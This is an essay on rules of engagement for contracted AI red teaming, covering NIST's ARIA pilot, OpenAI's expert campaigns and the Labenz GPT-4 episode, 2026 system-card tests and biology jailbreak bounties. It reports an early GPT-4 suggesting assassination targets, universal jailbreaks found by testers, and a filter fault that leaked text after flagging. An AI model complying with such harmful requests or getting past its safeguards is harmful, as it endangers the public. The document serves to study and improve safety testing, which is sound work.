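# Rules of engagement and the handling of hazardous outputs in contracted AI red teaming

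## What rules of engagement settle before a test begins

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to cybersecurity and military practice. AI developers do some red teaming with their own staff and some with outsiders, including biologists, security researchers and nonprofit evaluators. In contracted red teaming, outsiders test under an agreement with the developer, whether for a fee, a prize or no payment. The rules of engagement are the permissions, limits and duties that the two sides agree on before the test begins.

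A tester needs those permissions in writing because the job requires breaking the developer's usage policies. These policies forbid customers from seeking help with, for example, a biological weapon, but a tester has to ask for that help many times and under many pretexts to find out whether the model gives it. In the developer's logs, these requests look like an attacker's, and the agreement is often the only way to tell the two apart. Without it, the tester has broken the terms of service and may lose the account, and in a few fields may have committed a crime.

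A successful test produces dangerous text that needs guarding. If a tester elicits a usable step towards a weapon, meaning they get the model to produce it, that text sits on the developer's servers, probably on the tester's laptop, and perhaps in a screenshot attached to the report. Such text is called hazardous output, which is model output that could help someone cause serious harm, or that is illegal to make or hold. The wider term is information hazard, a risk that arises from true information spreading to people who could misuse it. The prompt that elicited the output can be an information hazard too, since it may work for the next person who tries it.

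### The template from computer security

Computer security had to solve the problem of permission long before language models existed. Organizations hire penetration testers to break into their systems with the tools real intruders use, and without authorization the testers would be intruders themselves. SANS, a security training company, offers a worksheet for agreeing on the rules, with the stated aim of keeping testers out of prison. SANS also warns that a test with badly drawn rules will be of low value at best.

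The standard reference is *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-115. It defines rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints on a security test. The rules give the team "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions". An ordinary assessment plan covers much of the same material, but rules of engagement also authorize acts that the organization's own policies usually prohibit, such as an attack meant to compromise a system.

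Their template has seven parts, which organizations may rearrange.

The introduction names the parties and the purpose, and defines the scope in terms of actions and expected outcomes. It also records assumptions, limitations and risks, and how the team will reduce the risks. The logistics section names everyone involved, with any applicable clearances or background checks, and sets the schedule, location and equipment. The parties must also agree on how to tell the testers' machines from everyone else's.

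The next section covers communication, mostly about incidents. The parties write down what would halt the test, whom to call, and what the team does if it damages the network or a real adversary attacks during the test. They also agree on how the team gets permission to restart. A separate section lists the target systems and an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may touch.

The section on execution lists allowed and forbidden techniques, including whether testers may create or change files and what they must do with those files afterwards. Testers who check locks and doors carry a signed form to show the police. The next section covers how the team gathers, stores, transmits and destroys data. The last two sections cover reporting and signatures. At a minimum, the team leader and the organization's senior management sign that they understand the scope and boundaries, so management has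 agreed to the authorized attacks in advance.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting test results, storing them in isolation and limiting access to people whose role requires it, because a list of an organization's weak points would show an intruder where to attack. Deleting a file isn't enough to clear it, since recovery software can restore it. Some organizations bar outside testers from accessing any test data after the final report is delivered. In that case, someone inside the organization should check that the testers wiped their copies. Legal departments may also require testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information.

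Under the guide, testers also state in advance which network addresses they will use, so that administrators can distinguish the test from a real attack. If it suits the purpose of the test, administrators can set their monitoring systems to ignore those addresses. When a test runs over another provider's network, that provider's staff may mistake it for an attack, and it may violate the provider's policies even though the target's management has approved it.

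### What a language model changes

Much of the template carries over to AI. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, keeps the structure and adds entries for the model version, the date of access, the system instructions, the filters, the connected tools and the state of the model's memory. The parties should also settle whether testers may create accounts, retain outputs or exceed normal rate limits. These additions are sensible, but the harder differences are in what counts as a finding and who is watching the tester.

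A penetration tester's report is dangerous mainly because of the vulnerability it describes, and most of that danger ends when the organization fixes it. If a model gives a working route to a toxin, the route will still work after the developer retrains the model, so the rules on storing and destroying hazardous outputs have to cover a much longer period. Keeping the text allows others to check the finding later but also creates a risk of theft. Child sexual abuse material is the extreme case, since the law may forbid anyone to make or hold it, and a developer can't authorize what a criminal statute prohibits.

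Success is also harder to recognize than in penetration testing, where the tester either has administrator rights on the server or doesn't. Whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone build a weapon is a matter of degree, and a fluent answer may be wrong in a way that only a specialist notices. A specialist therefore has to read the output, and the rules must allow it. The AI Research Center wants the scoring rule written before anyone knows the results, and treats terms such as "unsafe" and "successful attack" as conclusions that need a definition. That seems right, but it is expensive when few people are qualified to read the output and the material is too sensitive to email to them.

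Rules of engagement also settle how the developer's policing of users applies to the tester. A developer's safeguards, its measures against misuse, include the model's trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account enforcement. Account enforcement means the warnings, suspensions, bans and referrals that follow when an account is flagged for abuse. A tester who does the job well will trigger it, quite possibly before finding anything. The usual remedy, similar to the list of ignored network addresses, is an exempt account, which the developer has shielded from some or all account enforcement.

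An exempt account changes what the test measures. Scarfone and colleagues observe that a firewall between tester and target may block part of the test and hide real vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to remove it. But an ordinary attacker has to get past it. Suppose a tester needs four hundred flagged prompts to find a weakness, and the developer would have banned any other customer after twenty. The finding is then true of the model but misleading about the whole service. Without an exemption, a ban may end the work early and leave the developer with a clean result from an incomplete test. Either arrangement can be reasonable, provided that the report states which one applied.

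Many people test models without a contract, and for them the closest equivalent to rules of engagement is a safe harbor. A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits or prosecution. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. One doesn't guarantee the other, since a company's automated systems may ban a researcher whom the company has no wish to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed safe harbors for AI testing in 2024.

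Any set of rules for this work therefore has to answer three questions.

1. What may testers elicit? The answer may be anything at all, anything short of a stated line, or only a harmless stand-in.
2. What may anyone keep, and who may keep it? This covers prompts, outputs, notes and reports, and the right to publish them.
3. How does the developer treat the tester's account? It may exempt the account, watch it like any other, or leave the matter unsaid.

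Silence is a common answer to the third question, and testers may learn what it means only when an account stops working.

### A harmless example: NIST's ARIA pilot

The mechanics are easiest to see where nothing dangerous is at stake, as in the pilot of NIST's research program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Testers were asked to attack applications whose secrets were the plots of television series. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven applications. Each application went through scripted prompts, then red teaming, then field testing, in which people used it normally. According to the AI Research Center, 51 red teamers took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

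The same report, AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025), reproduces the red teamers' instructions, which were to "reveal vulnerabilities" and to make the application's guardrails fail in three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the red teamer tried to get | What it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Plot twists and endings, or a refusal to give harmless facts about a show | Private, proprietary or dangerous information |
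| Meal Planner | Recipes that broke the user's stated dietary needs, or a refusal to give suitable ones | Risks of personalization, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | False travel information, confidently stated | Confident falsehoods in general |

In the first scenario, the information was off limits only because NIST had declared it so. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that evaluators can't test some things directly, and gives the example of personal data, which NIST would not use. A proxy scenario removes the specific risk, the "what", and keeps the behavior around it, the "how". On this view, a person trying to get an application to reveal a season finale behaves much like a person trying to get it to reveal a private address. Some tests of biological knowledge use harmless substitute tasks for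 the same reason.

NIST set the boundaries in "test packets", short documents that list the prohibited and permitted outcomes for each scenario. Developers built their applications to follow the packets, and assessors judged the conversations against them. A guardrail failed if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so an application that refused every question about a series would also have failed. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, a set of slides, advised testers to learn the red lines first and encouraged them to run the scenarios several times. It also listed the measures of success: the number and type of vulnerabilities, the success rate of attacks, and the number of conversational turns per successful attack.

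All three questions were easy to settle in the pilot. Testers could elicit any output they could get. NIST's interface logged every conversation, and under the plan the participating developers would receive all evaluation data for further study. The program's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still lists a Data Transfer Agreement between the agency and the participants that covered software, access credentials and AI-generated data. Developers gave NIST credentials for their applications, and the rules barred applications from adapting to a user from one session to the next, so a tester could not build up a bad record with an application by sending hostile prompts.

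Harmless content also let the organizers recruit widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public round on the same three scenarios in September and October 2024, which was open to any US resident aged 18 or over and enrolled 457 people. The organizers wanted a large, mixed group because, in their view, in-house red teams often lack diversity, aren't sufficiently blinded, and favor the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. These criticisms apply at least as well to tests for weapons knowledge, but a large, mixed group is much harder to use there because each additional tester is one more person who may see a hazardous output.

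Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations from all three levels of testing. On whether a guardrail had been violated, NIST's non-calibrated count has 185 yes, 445 no and 111 "unable to determine", so annotators couldn't tell in about 15 percent of the cases where they reached the question. (A smaller calibrated count has 49 yes and 218 no.) The questionnaire for red teamers also included a question about whether it had been obvious when a violation occurred. Disputes over whether a laboratory protocol is usable are to be expected, since it can be hard to tell even whether a chatbot has given away a plot or broken a diet.

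According to the AI Research Center, a successful attack in such a test proves that a failure was possible under the test's conditions, while a failed attack proves only that these testers didn't find one with the methods they used, and others might. The center adds that neither outcome shows how often ordinary users would encounter the problem. NIST's scores for one of the TV applications illustrate this last point, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The item for guardrail violations scored 5.40 under red teaming and 3.26 under ordinary use in field testing. Yet the overall score was worse in field testing, 4.29 against 3.55, because it averages the annotators' labels with the testers' own impressions, and the field testers' impressions were poor.

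The larger doubt is whether findings about spoilers apply to dangerous information. Schwartz and colleagues expect tools built from "validated proxies" to carry over to similar real settings. That condition is fair, but all three scenarios were harmless, so the pilot includes no comparison with real hazards that could validate the proxies. The developers tuned these applications to protect plots, whereas a commercial model's defenses against weapons questions come from different training and separate filters. Any viewer can recognize a spoiler, and a red teamer who extracts one has nothing to fear from the police, the developer or a thief. The pilot is therefore good evidence about how to organize a test but weak evidence about how any model would behave when the protected information concerns a pathogen. NIST has continued with the approach and published a planning manual for ARIA-style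 evaluations in September 2026.

### Whether the rules keep testers from the worst cases

Rules of engagement make a test safer. They also make its findings easier to interpret, because readers can see which system the testers attacked, what access they had, and what counted as success. But the same rules may lead testers away from the outputs that matter most.

The AI Research Center addresses a version of this objection, that detailed rules constrain testers and make the exercise predictable. It concedes that this happens when the rules dictate every prompt. It proposes fixing the target, the authority, the safety boundary, the standard of evidence and the route for escalation, and leaving testers free within them. This is a good answer to the concern about scripted testing, but it helps much less when the safety boundary excludes the most dangerous output, because testers cannot examine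 that output however much freedom they have within the boundary.

In their guide to security testing, Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that goes on the exclude list because the organization considers it too critical for a particular type of test. That is a sound reason to leave it out, but an intruder might start there for the same reason. They also point out that testers often work within set hours and real attackers don't. The guide warns that testers may learn too little about the organization's security if they are cautious, and may bring down the network if they are bold.

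With language models, the disagreement is about how much a tester can learn by stopping early. Suppose a model readily and correctly gives the first two steps of a forbidden ten-step procedure. One reasonable view is that this already shows the safeguards failed, and that asking for the other eight steps would add danger but little knowledge. The other view is that the later steps may be the difficult ones, where the model would have refused or made mistakes, so stopping early leaves the developer unable to tell a serious failure from a trivial one. Which view is right depends on how well the early steps predict the later ones, which probably varies by subject and can't be known unless someone has examined the later steps.

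Vague rules can have the same effect without forbidding anything. A tester who doesn't know whether a line of questioning will lead to losing the account or breach the NDA has good reason to stay well short of the limit. The report may then show a clean result without mentioning the attempts the tester decided not to make. The AI Research Center advises making the authorization precise enough that testers can push hard up to the boundary without guessing where it is.

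## OpenAI's expert testing campaigns since 2022

OpenAI has invited outside experts to attack its models since early 2022, when it was preparing to release the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper by its staff (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), is the fullest public description of how it runs these tests. The paper calls each effort a campaign, meaning a test with a defined scope, such as one model or one kind of risk.

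Outside testers bring knowledge that OpenAI lacks, and their independence makes the results easier to trust. In the DALL-E tests, red teamers found that they could get sexually explicit images by describing innocent things that look similar. OpenAI strengthened its defenses before releasing the system.

### Choosing the testers and the model

Before a campaign, OpenAI staff who have seen the early evaluation results, and can guess what the new model may be able to do, draw up threat models describing who might misuse the system and how. Ideally, each area of testing starts from the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI recruits testers based on the answers. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, while for DALL-E 3 it put more emphasis on misinformation and biased images. The company writes the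 first list of testing areas, and testers can add to it later. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest using internal teams where legal or intellectual property concerns make outside testing impractical.

OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will get. An early version without safety measures can show what the model is capable of, although it is awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do. Later versions have trained refusals and perhaps filters, which testers can try to defeat. But even the most complete pre-release version may lack policy enforcement and the systems that detect and respond to abuse. Only the released product has all of these, and by then the public is using it too. Pre-launch testers can therefore learn whether the model will answer a dangerous question, but often not whether OpenAI would notice the question and close the account.

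### What the instructions permit

Testers may receive a description of the model and its safeguards, guidance on the interface, a list of priority risks and directions for recording results. Ahmad and colleagues write that testers in exploratory campaigns often get open-ended instructions and may probe the model as they like, while in structured campaigns OpenAI may specify the subjects, the threat models and the format for reporting findings.

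Open-ended instructions let testers follow up on unexpected results. With DALL-E 3, this kind of testing exposed weaknesses around misleading images and pictures of self-harm, as well as jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) for sexually explicit content. Structured campaigns produce results that are easier to compare, and they suit subjects where OpenAI already knows which risks it is worried about. However, a virologist assigned to one stage of one scenario may have little reason to report something odd in another.

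The choice of style also affects how much dangerous material a campaign generates. Under open-ended instructions, each tester has to decide how far to pursue a question about weapons. A threat model written in advance could include a stopping point, but Ahmad and colleagues publish neither stopping points nor a list of forbidden subjects. Their appendix lists areas to cover, including how the model might affect the creation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but a tester couldn't work out from that entry how much of a protocol to request. The published scope of the campaign for o1, a family of reasoning models, is just as general. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), it covered resistance to jailbreaks, prompts about planning real-world attacks, safe use in the natural sciences, and the models' ability to do AI research.

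The interface also affects what testers can do and see. A programming interface (API) lets them send prompts by script, while the ordinary product shows them what customers would see. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers side by side. A platform built for data labeling steers testers into specific tasks, so they may have less freedom in practice than even broad written instructions appear to give them.

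### A growing store of dangerous records

OpenAI instructs each tester to document findings, usually in a set format. A typical record contains the prompt and output, or the whole conversation, along with the risk category and a rating such as low, medium or high. It may also contain notes on how the tester chose the rating. A complete record about a weapon therefore includes an attack that worked, the text it produced and a specialist's opinion of how dangerous that text is. The opinion may be the most sensitive part, because it would show a layperson which answers are usable.

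After a campaign, OpenAI staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and then reuse the material. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red teamers' own. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten the bad ones. In the GPT-4 campaign, red teamers found that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in simple encodings, which led OpenAI to build further tests of that ability.

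OpenAI reuses records from expert campaigns in automated tests because the campaigns take a lot of time and money, while an automated test can run again on every later model. This also gives OpenAI a reason to keep the prompts for years and to write more prompts based on them. An automated test needs the prompt and a description of the right behavior, so OpenAI could often delete the dangerous answer once someone has graded it, unless a second expert needs to check the rating.

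Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and they call for "control of information, stringent access protocols, and responsible disclosure practices". They don't explain what these measures consist of at OpenAI. They give no retention period, deletion procedure or list of who may read the records. They also don't say whether testers may keep their own notes and screenshots, or whether anyone checks that testers have deleted them. In its 2008 guide to security testing, NIST asked for most of this in writing. OpenAI's contracts may well cover it, but outsiders can't tell how strict the terms are.

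### The GPT-4 red team and Nathan Labenz

Nathan Labenz, whose company was an early OpenAI customer, got a preview of GPT-4 in August 2022 and asked to join the safety review. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (Labenz, 2023) describes a campaign with about 30 participants, of whom perhaps half were engaged. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. Labenz had heard that others earned $100 an hour, but he took no pay and worked 80 hours a week for two months.

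The first version he tested would do almost anything. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse every unsafe category of request, but by his account it still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. His story also shows that open-ended permission achieves little by itself. He writes that most of the testers had almost no skill at writing prompts and repeatedly underestimated the model because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step.

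Labenz supported the release of GPT-4 but believed that OpenAI didn't have it under control. He asked whether the company had set conditions for releasing it, and staff said they couldn't discuss that. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration but had never used the model. Meanwhile, another red teamer he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. Staff called him to a video meeting and removed him from the red team, saying he had been talking to people outside the company. The board member then wrote that she had heard of his indiscretions and would pursue the matter internally.

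OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied in public, so this is only Labenz's account. He doesn't say in the essay which confidentiality terms he had accepted, which makes it hard to judge whether he broke any. The company had an ordinary reason to object, since GPT-4 was secret, rumors about it were circulating, and he was discussing it with people who had no connection to OpenAI.

Still, by his account, Labenz passed on an opinion about the model and the company's readiness, which would not help anyone build a weapon. A rule that forbids all outside conversation treats that opinion the same as a working jailbreak. It would have been better to give testers a named contact outside the product team, or a stated right to approach the board. NIST's template has the parties agree in advance on whom to call when something goes wrong during a test, but Labenz mentions no equivalent for testers worried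 about the company itself.

The penalty was loss of access, which a developer can impose without going to court. Losing access is serious for many testers, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Ahmad and colleagues observe that red teamers often have research or business interests of their own, and that seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage. Labenz waited about a year before speaking publicly. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, dates his public account to 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Labenz writes that he had stayed silent partly to avoid popularizing criminal uses and partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

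Confidentiality seems to have been much looser after GPT-4's release. In April 2023, members of the red team spoke to the Financial Times (2023). One described trying to make the model recommend conversion therapy, which it resisted. Another, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, criticized a new feature that let ChatGPT act through other companies' services. So testers could criticize OpenAI by name, but only once it was too late to affect the decision to release the model.

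Labenz wants testing organizations to write protections into their agreements and governments to establish that a developer can't cut off red teamers for reporting concerns. Both ideas are compatible with keeping hazardous outputs secret. He also raises the bolder idea of requiring developers of the largest models to allow public red teaming during training. That would end the confidentiality problem, but it could give the public access to models as compliant as the one that named assassination targets.

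### Harm to testers and the rules at labeling firms

Red teamers have to think like attackers and read the model's outputs. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalized groups. They call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent crucial, but they give no rates of pay and don't say whether a tester who has seen enough of one subject can switch to another.

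Developers also use data-labeling firms for this kind of work. The firms recruit large numbers of people to write prompts and rate answers, and they publish a little about their rules. Scale AI, whose Outlier platform supplies such workers, promises advance notice of sensitive subjects, weekly wellness sessions and the right to leave any project without losing future work. It also quotes a contributor who says workers may skip any task that makes them uncomfortable.

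Some workers describe a different experience. The news agency AFP reports lawsuits accusing Scale AI of exposing workers to traumatizing content without adequate safeguards. Plaintiffs' examples include having to talk with a chatbot about how to commit suicide or poison someone. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a student recalls being assured that an Outlier project would contain no nudity, then encountering a transcript of pornographic audio. That project was general labeling rather than red teaming, but advance notice fails in the same way if the firm doesn't know what the material contains. The right to leave also protects people less if they depend on each task for income. According to AFP, another Scale AI subsidiary, Remotasks, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take hours, compared with the $100 an hour that Labenz heard about.

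Lists of forbidden subjects are harder to find. A source told The Guardian that Scale AI doesn't take on projects involving child sexual abuse material or pornography, and that it shuts down tasks when someone flags inappropriate content. Futurism describes leaked safety guidelines from another labeling firm, Surge AI. The guidelines were last updated in July 2024, and their topics include medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence. No labeling firm appears to have published the full instructions it gives to red teamers, so it isn't clear whether a worker who elicits something dangerous must stop, report it or simply paste it into the form.

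### What OpenAI allowed outside testers to do in 2026

OpenAI's recent campaigns on the most dangerous subjects differ greatly from the GPT-4 red team. OpenAI now relies on specialist organizations, several of which have tested successive models. The evidence comes mainly from system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, and from the testers' own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers tests from June and July. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September, and the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, followed in December.

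| Testers and model | What they attempted | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Four private firms, GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity | On, through an endpoint that mirrored the product |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 | Jailbreaks, over several rounds | On, and revised in response to findings |
| Four private firms, GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact | On, with feedback on which stage blocked a request |
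| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Measuring biological capabilities | Classifiers off; some tests used a version without biological refusals |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Checking that it refuses harmful requests and allows benign ones | On |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological capabilities and refusals | Three setups: all on, classifiers off, and no biological safeguards |

OpenAI gave four firms more than a month to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards across many different harmful requests. To help the firms, OpenAI showed them information that no real attacker could see, including the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the labels its classifiers assigned. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

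AISI also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and its results were more worrying. In every round up to the launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and some let the model carry out long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The extra access must have helped AISI, so its times don't show how long a criminal would need. But the repeated findings suggest that fixing each reported jailbreak left the underlying weakness in place.

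For GPT-6 Astra, the four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to get the model to do things that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model retained. This is a sensible measure for hacking, where an attacker may need hundreds of steps. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology, where it worries less about a single bad answer than about repeated, tailored help. But an attack that falls short of the criteria may still have produced a page of hazardous text. OpenAI asks testers to submit the full course of an attack so that it can reproduce the result, and neither card gives a deadline for anyone to delete that material.

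SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra makes the strongest case for also testing with safeguards off. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. One of its benchmarks tests whether the model will help evade the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. The model refused every time with all safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the classifiers off. The classifiers had been hiding a gap in the model's own training, which a tester limited to the finished product would have missed. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

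In cybersecurity, outside testers may develop working attacks. The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra in sealed environments without public internet access, where it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Some of the model's attacks used previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is reporting to those who can fix them. OpenAI is more cautious with its biological threat scenarios. It withholds the details from the public as information hazards but has shown them to selected outside experts, one visible example of the access protocols that Ahmad and colleagues call for.

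The cards contain much less about the testers' accounts. OpenAI lists bans alongside refusals and blocks as part of its defense against biological misuse, and it may restrict or suspend the accounts of users who repeatedly seek dangerous help. In describing the jailbreak tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether the firms' accounts were exempt from bans. If they were, the tests covered only the refusals and blocks.

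## Paid searches for universal jailbreaks in biology

OpenAI publishes little about its agreements with testing firms, but it is more open about the terms it offers people who search for universal jailbreaks in biology, as is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Both companies run bug bounties, a form of contracted red teaming in which the company pays only for each qualifying flaw found.

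Software companies have long bought reports of security holes this way, but paying for dangerous chatbot answers is newer. Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only scheme for its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the novelty when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. Google rewarded some kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security. OpenAI opened its own program that month.

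Both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on one question in three would leave an amateur weapon maker stuck. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that such a person needs detailed help at many separate steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which makes the chance of ten in a row about 0.6 percent. The model explains why universal jailbreaks are the priority, but it doesn't measure the risk, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could try again or look up the easy steps in a textbook.

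### The current terms

OpenAI (2026) described its current program in a July announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) gives some details of the previous round that the announcement leaves out. For Anthropic, the main source is its help page *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts, on a rolling basis | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts, on a rolling basis, through the bounty company HackerOne |
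| Model in scope | GPT-5.6 | A copy of the latest, most advanced model with its current filters |
| Target | A universal jailbreak that defeats a preset biosafety challenge (five questions in the GPT-5.5 round) | A novel, universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions |
| Reward | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion | Up to $35,000, on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy |
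| Account | An existing ChatGPT account, then access to a bounty platform | A new account under a HackerOne email alias, with free use of the model for testing only |
| Confidentiality | NDA; in the GPT-5.5 round it covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications | NDA; participants may disclose only that the program exists and that they take part |
| Use of the data | Not covered in the published terms | Anthropic may use, store, share and publish it indefinitely |

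OpenAI's publicly stated scope has lagged behind its releases. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI still named GPT-5.6 and the $50,000 reward, although it had published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September. It tells participants directly about changes in scope, so they may know of newer models in scope. Anthropic avoids this problem by describing the target as its latest model.

Anthropic gives testers a "model alias", a separate name under which they can call the model for free. In earlier rounds it gave them credits instead. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the alias made testing easier and stopped people from misusing the platform. Free access to a leading model is valuable in itself. Their count of attempts excludes participants if the filters refused 5 percent or less of their requests, since those people may have been using the model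 for something other than testing.

The alias and the special email address also let Anthropic identify testers' traffic, much as penetration testers declare their network addresses in advance. But neither company promises an exempt account in its published terms. Anthropic says one of its aims is to test whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities, which suggests that it leaves at least some monitoring on.

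Under the clause on data, Anthropic may keep everything a participant submits forever and owes nothing further in return. Like OpenAI, it reuses old attacks to test new defenses. Cunningham and colleagues compared several filter designs on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, all from people whose work had not been used to train the filters. The published terms contain no deletion date and no instruction to participants to destroy their own copies, though the NDA may have one.

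### How OpenAI's challenge changed

The first round, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened for applications on 17 July 2025. It covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get answers to all ten biological and chemical safety questions in a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Applicants sent their name, affiliation, a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan.

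For the second round, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI kept the ten questions and both prizes but added the condition that the winning prompt work "without prompting moderation". OpenAI doesn't define the phrase in public. If it means that no automatic check may flag the conversation, the challenge tested detection as well as refusal, and a tester who extracted all ten answers but was flagged on the last one would not win. That is closer to what an attacker faces over a long project, when one flagged conversation could lead to a ban.

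The third round opened in April 2026. OpenAI cut the challenge to five questions, all on biological safety, and limited it to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of its coding tool, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT was out of scope. OpenAI also dropped the $10,000 prize for succeeding with several prompts, leaving any reward for that to its discretion.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned this round into a permanent private program and doubled the main reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July. OpenAI doesn't mention in any of the four announcements how many people took part in earlier rounds or whether anybody won. It may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted a more determined search, or because somebody had and it wanted more such reports. The new reward is still modest next to OpenAI's top reward for conventional security flaws. Ticong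 (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, puts that at nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws.

### What Anthropic's bounties found

Anthropic has published far more results, mostly because its bounties tested a particular defense, Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and can cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic writes a list of rules, called the "constitution", that defines which content to allow and which to forbid. It then has a model generate thousands of examples of each and trains the filters on them.

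The 2024 bounty offered up to $15,000 per report and tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. From usage logs and a survey, they estimate 4,720 hours of work, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative.

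Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. The best single report matched the unguarded model's detail on five questions, and the best participant matched it on six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering the survey.

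This was a good result, but the prototype was too restrictive to sell. It would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a filter that strict should be hard to get past. One report did seem to succeed at first, but a fault in the installation had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the output filter flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the installation and not to the classifier. That is a fair assessment of the classifier, though an attacker would still have received the extra text.

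For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make an improved system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours over more than 300,000 chats. The defenses held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got through all eight questions. One used a method that Anthropic accepted as universal, and another used one that it considered borderline. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

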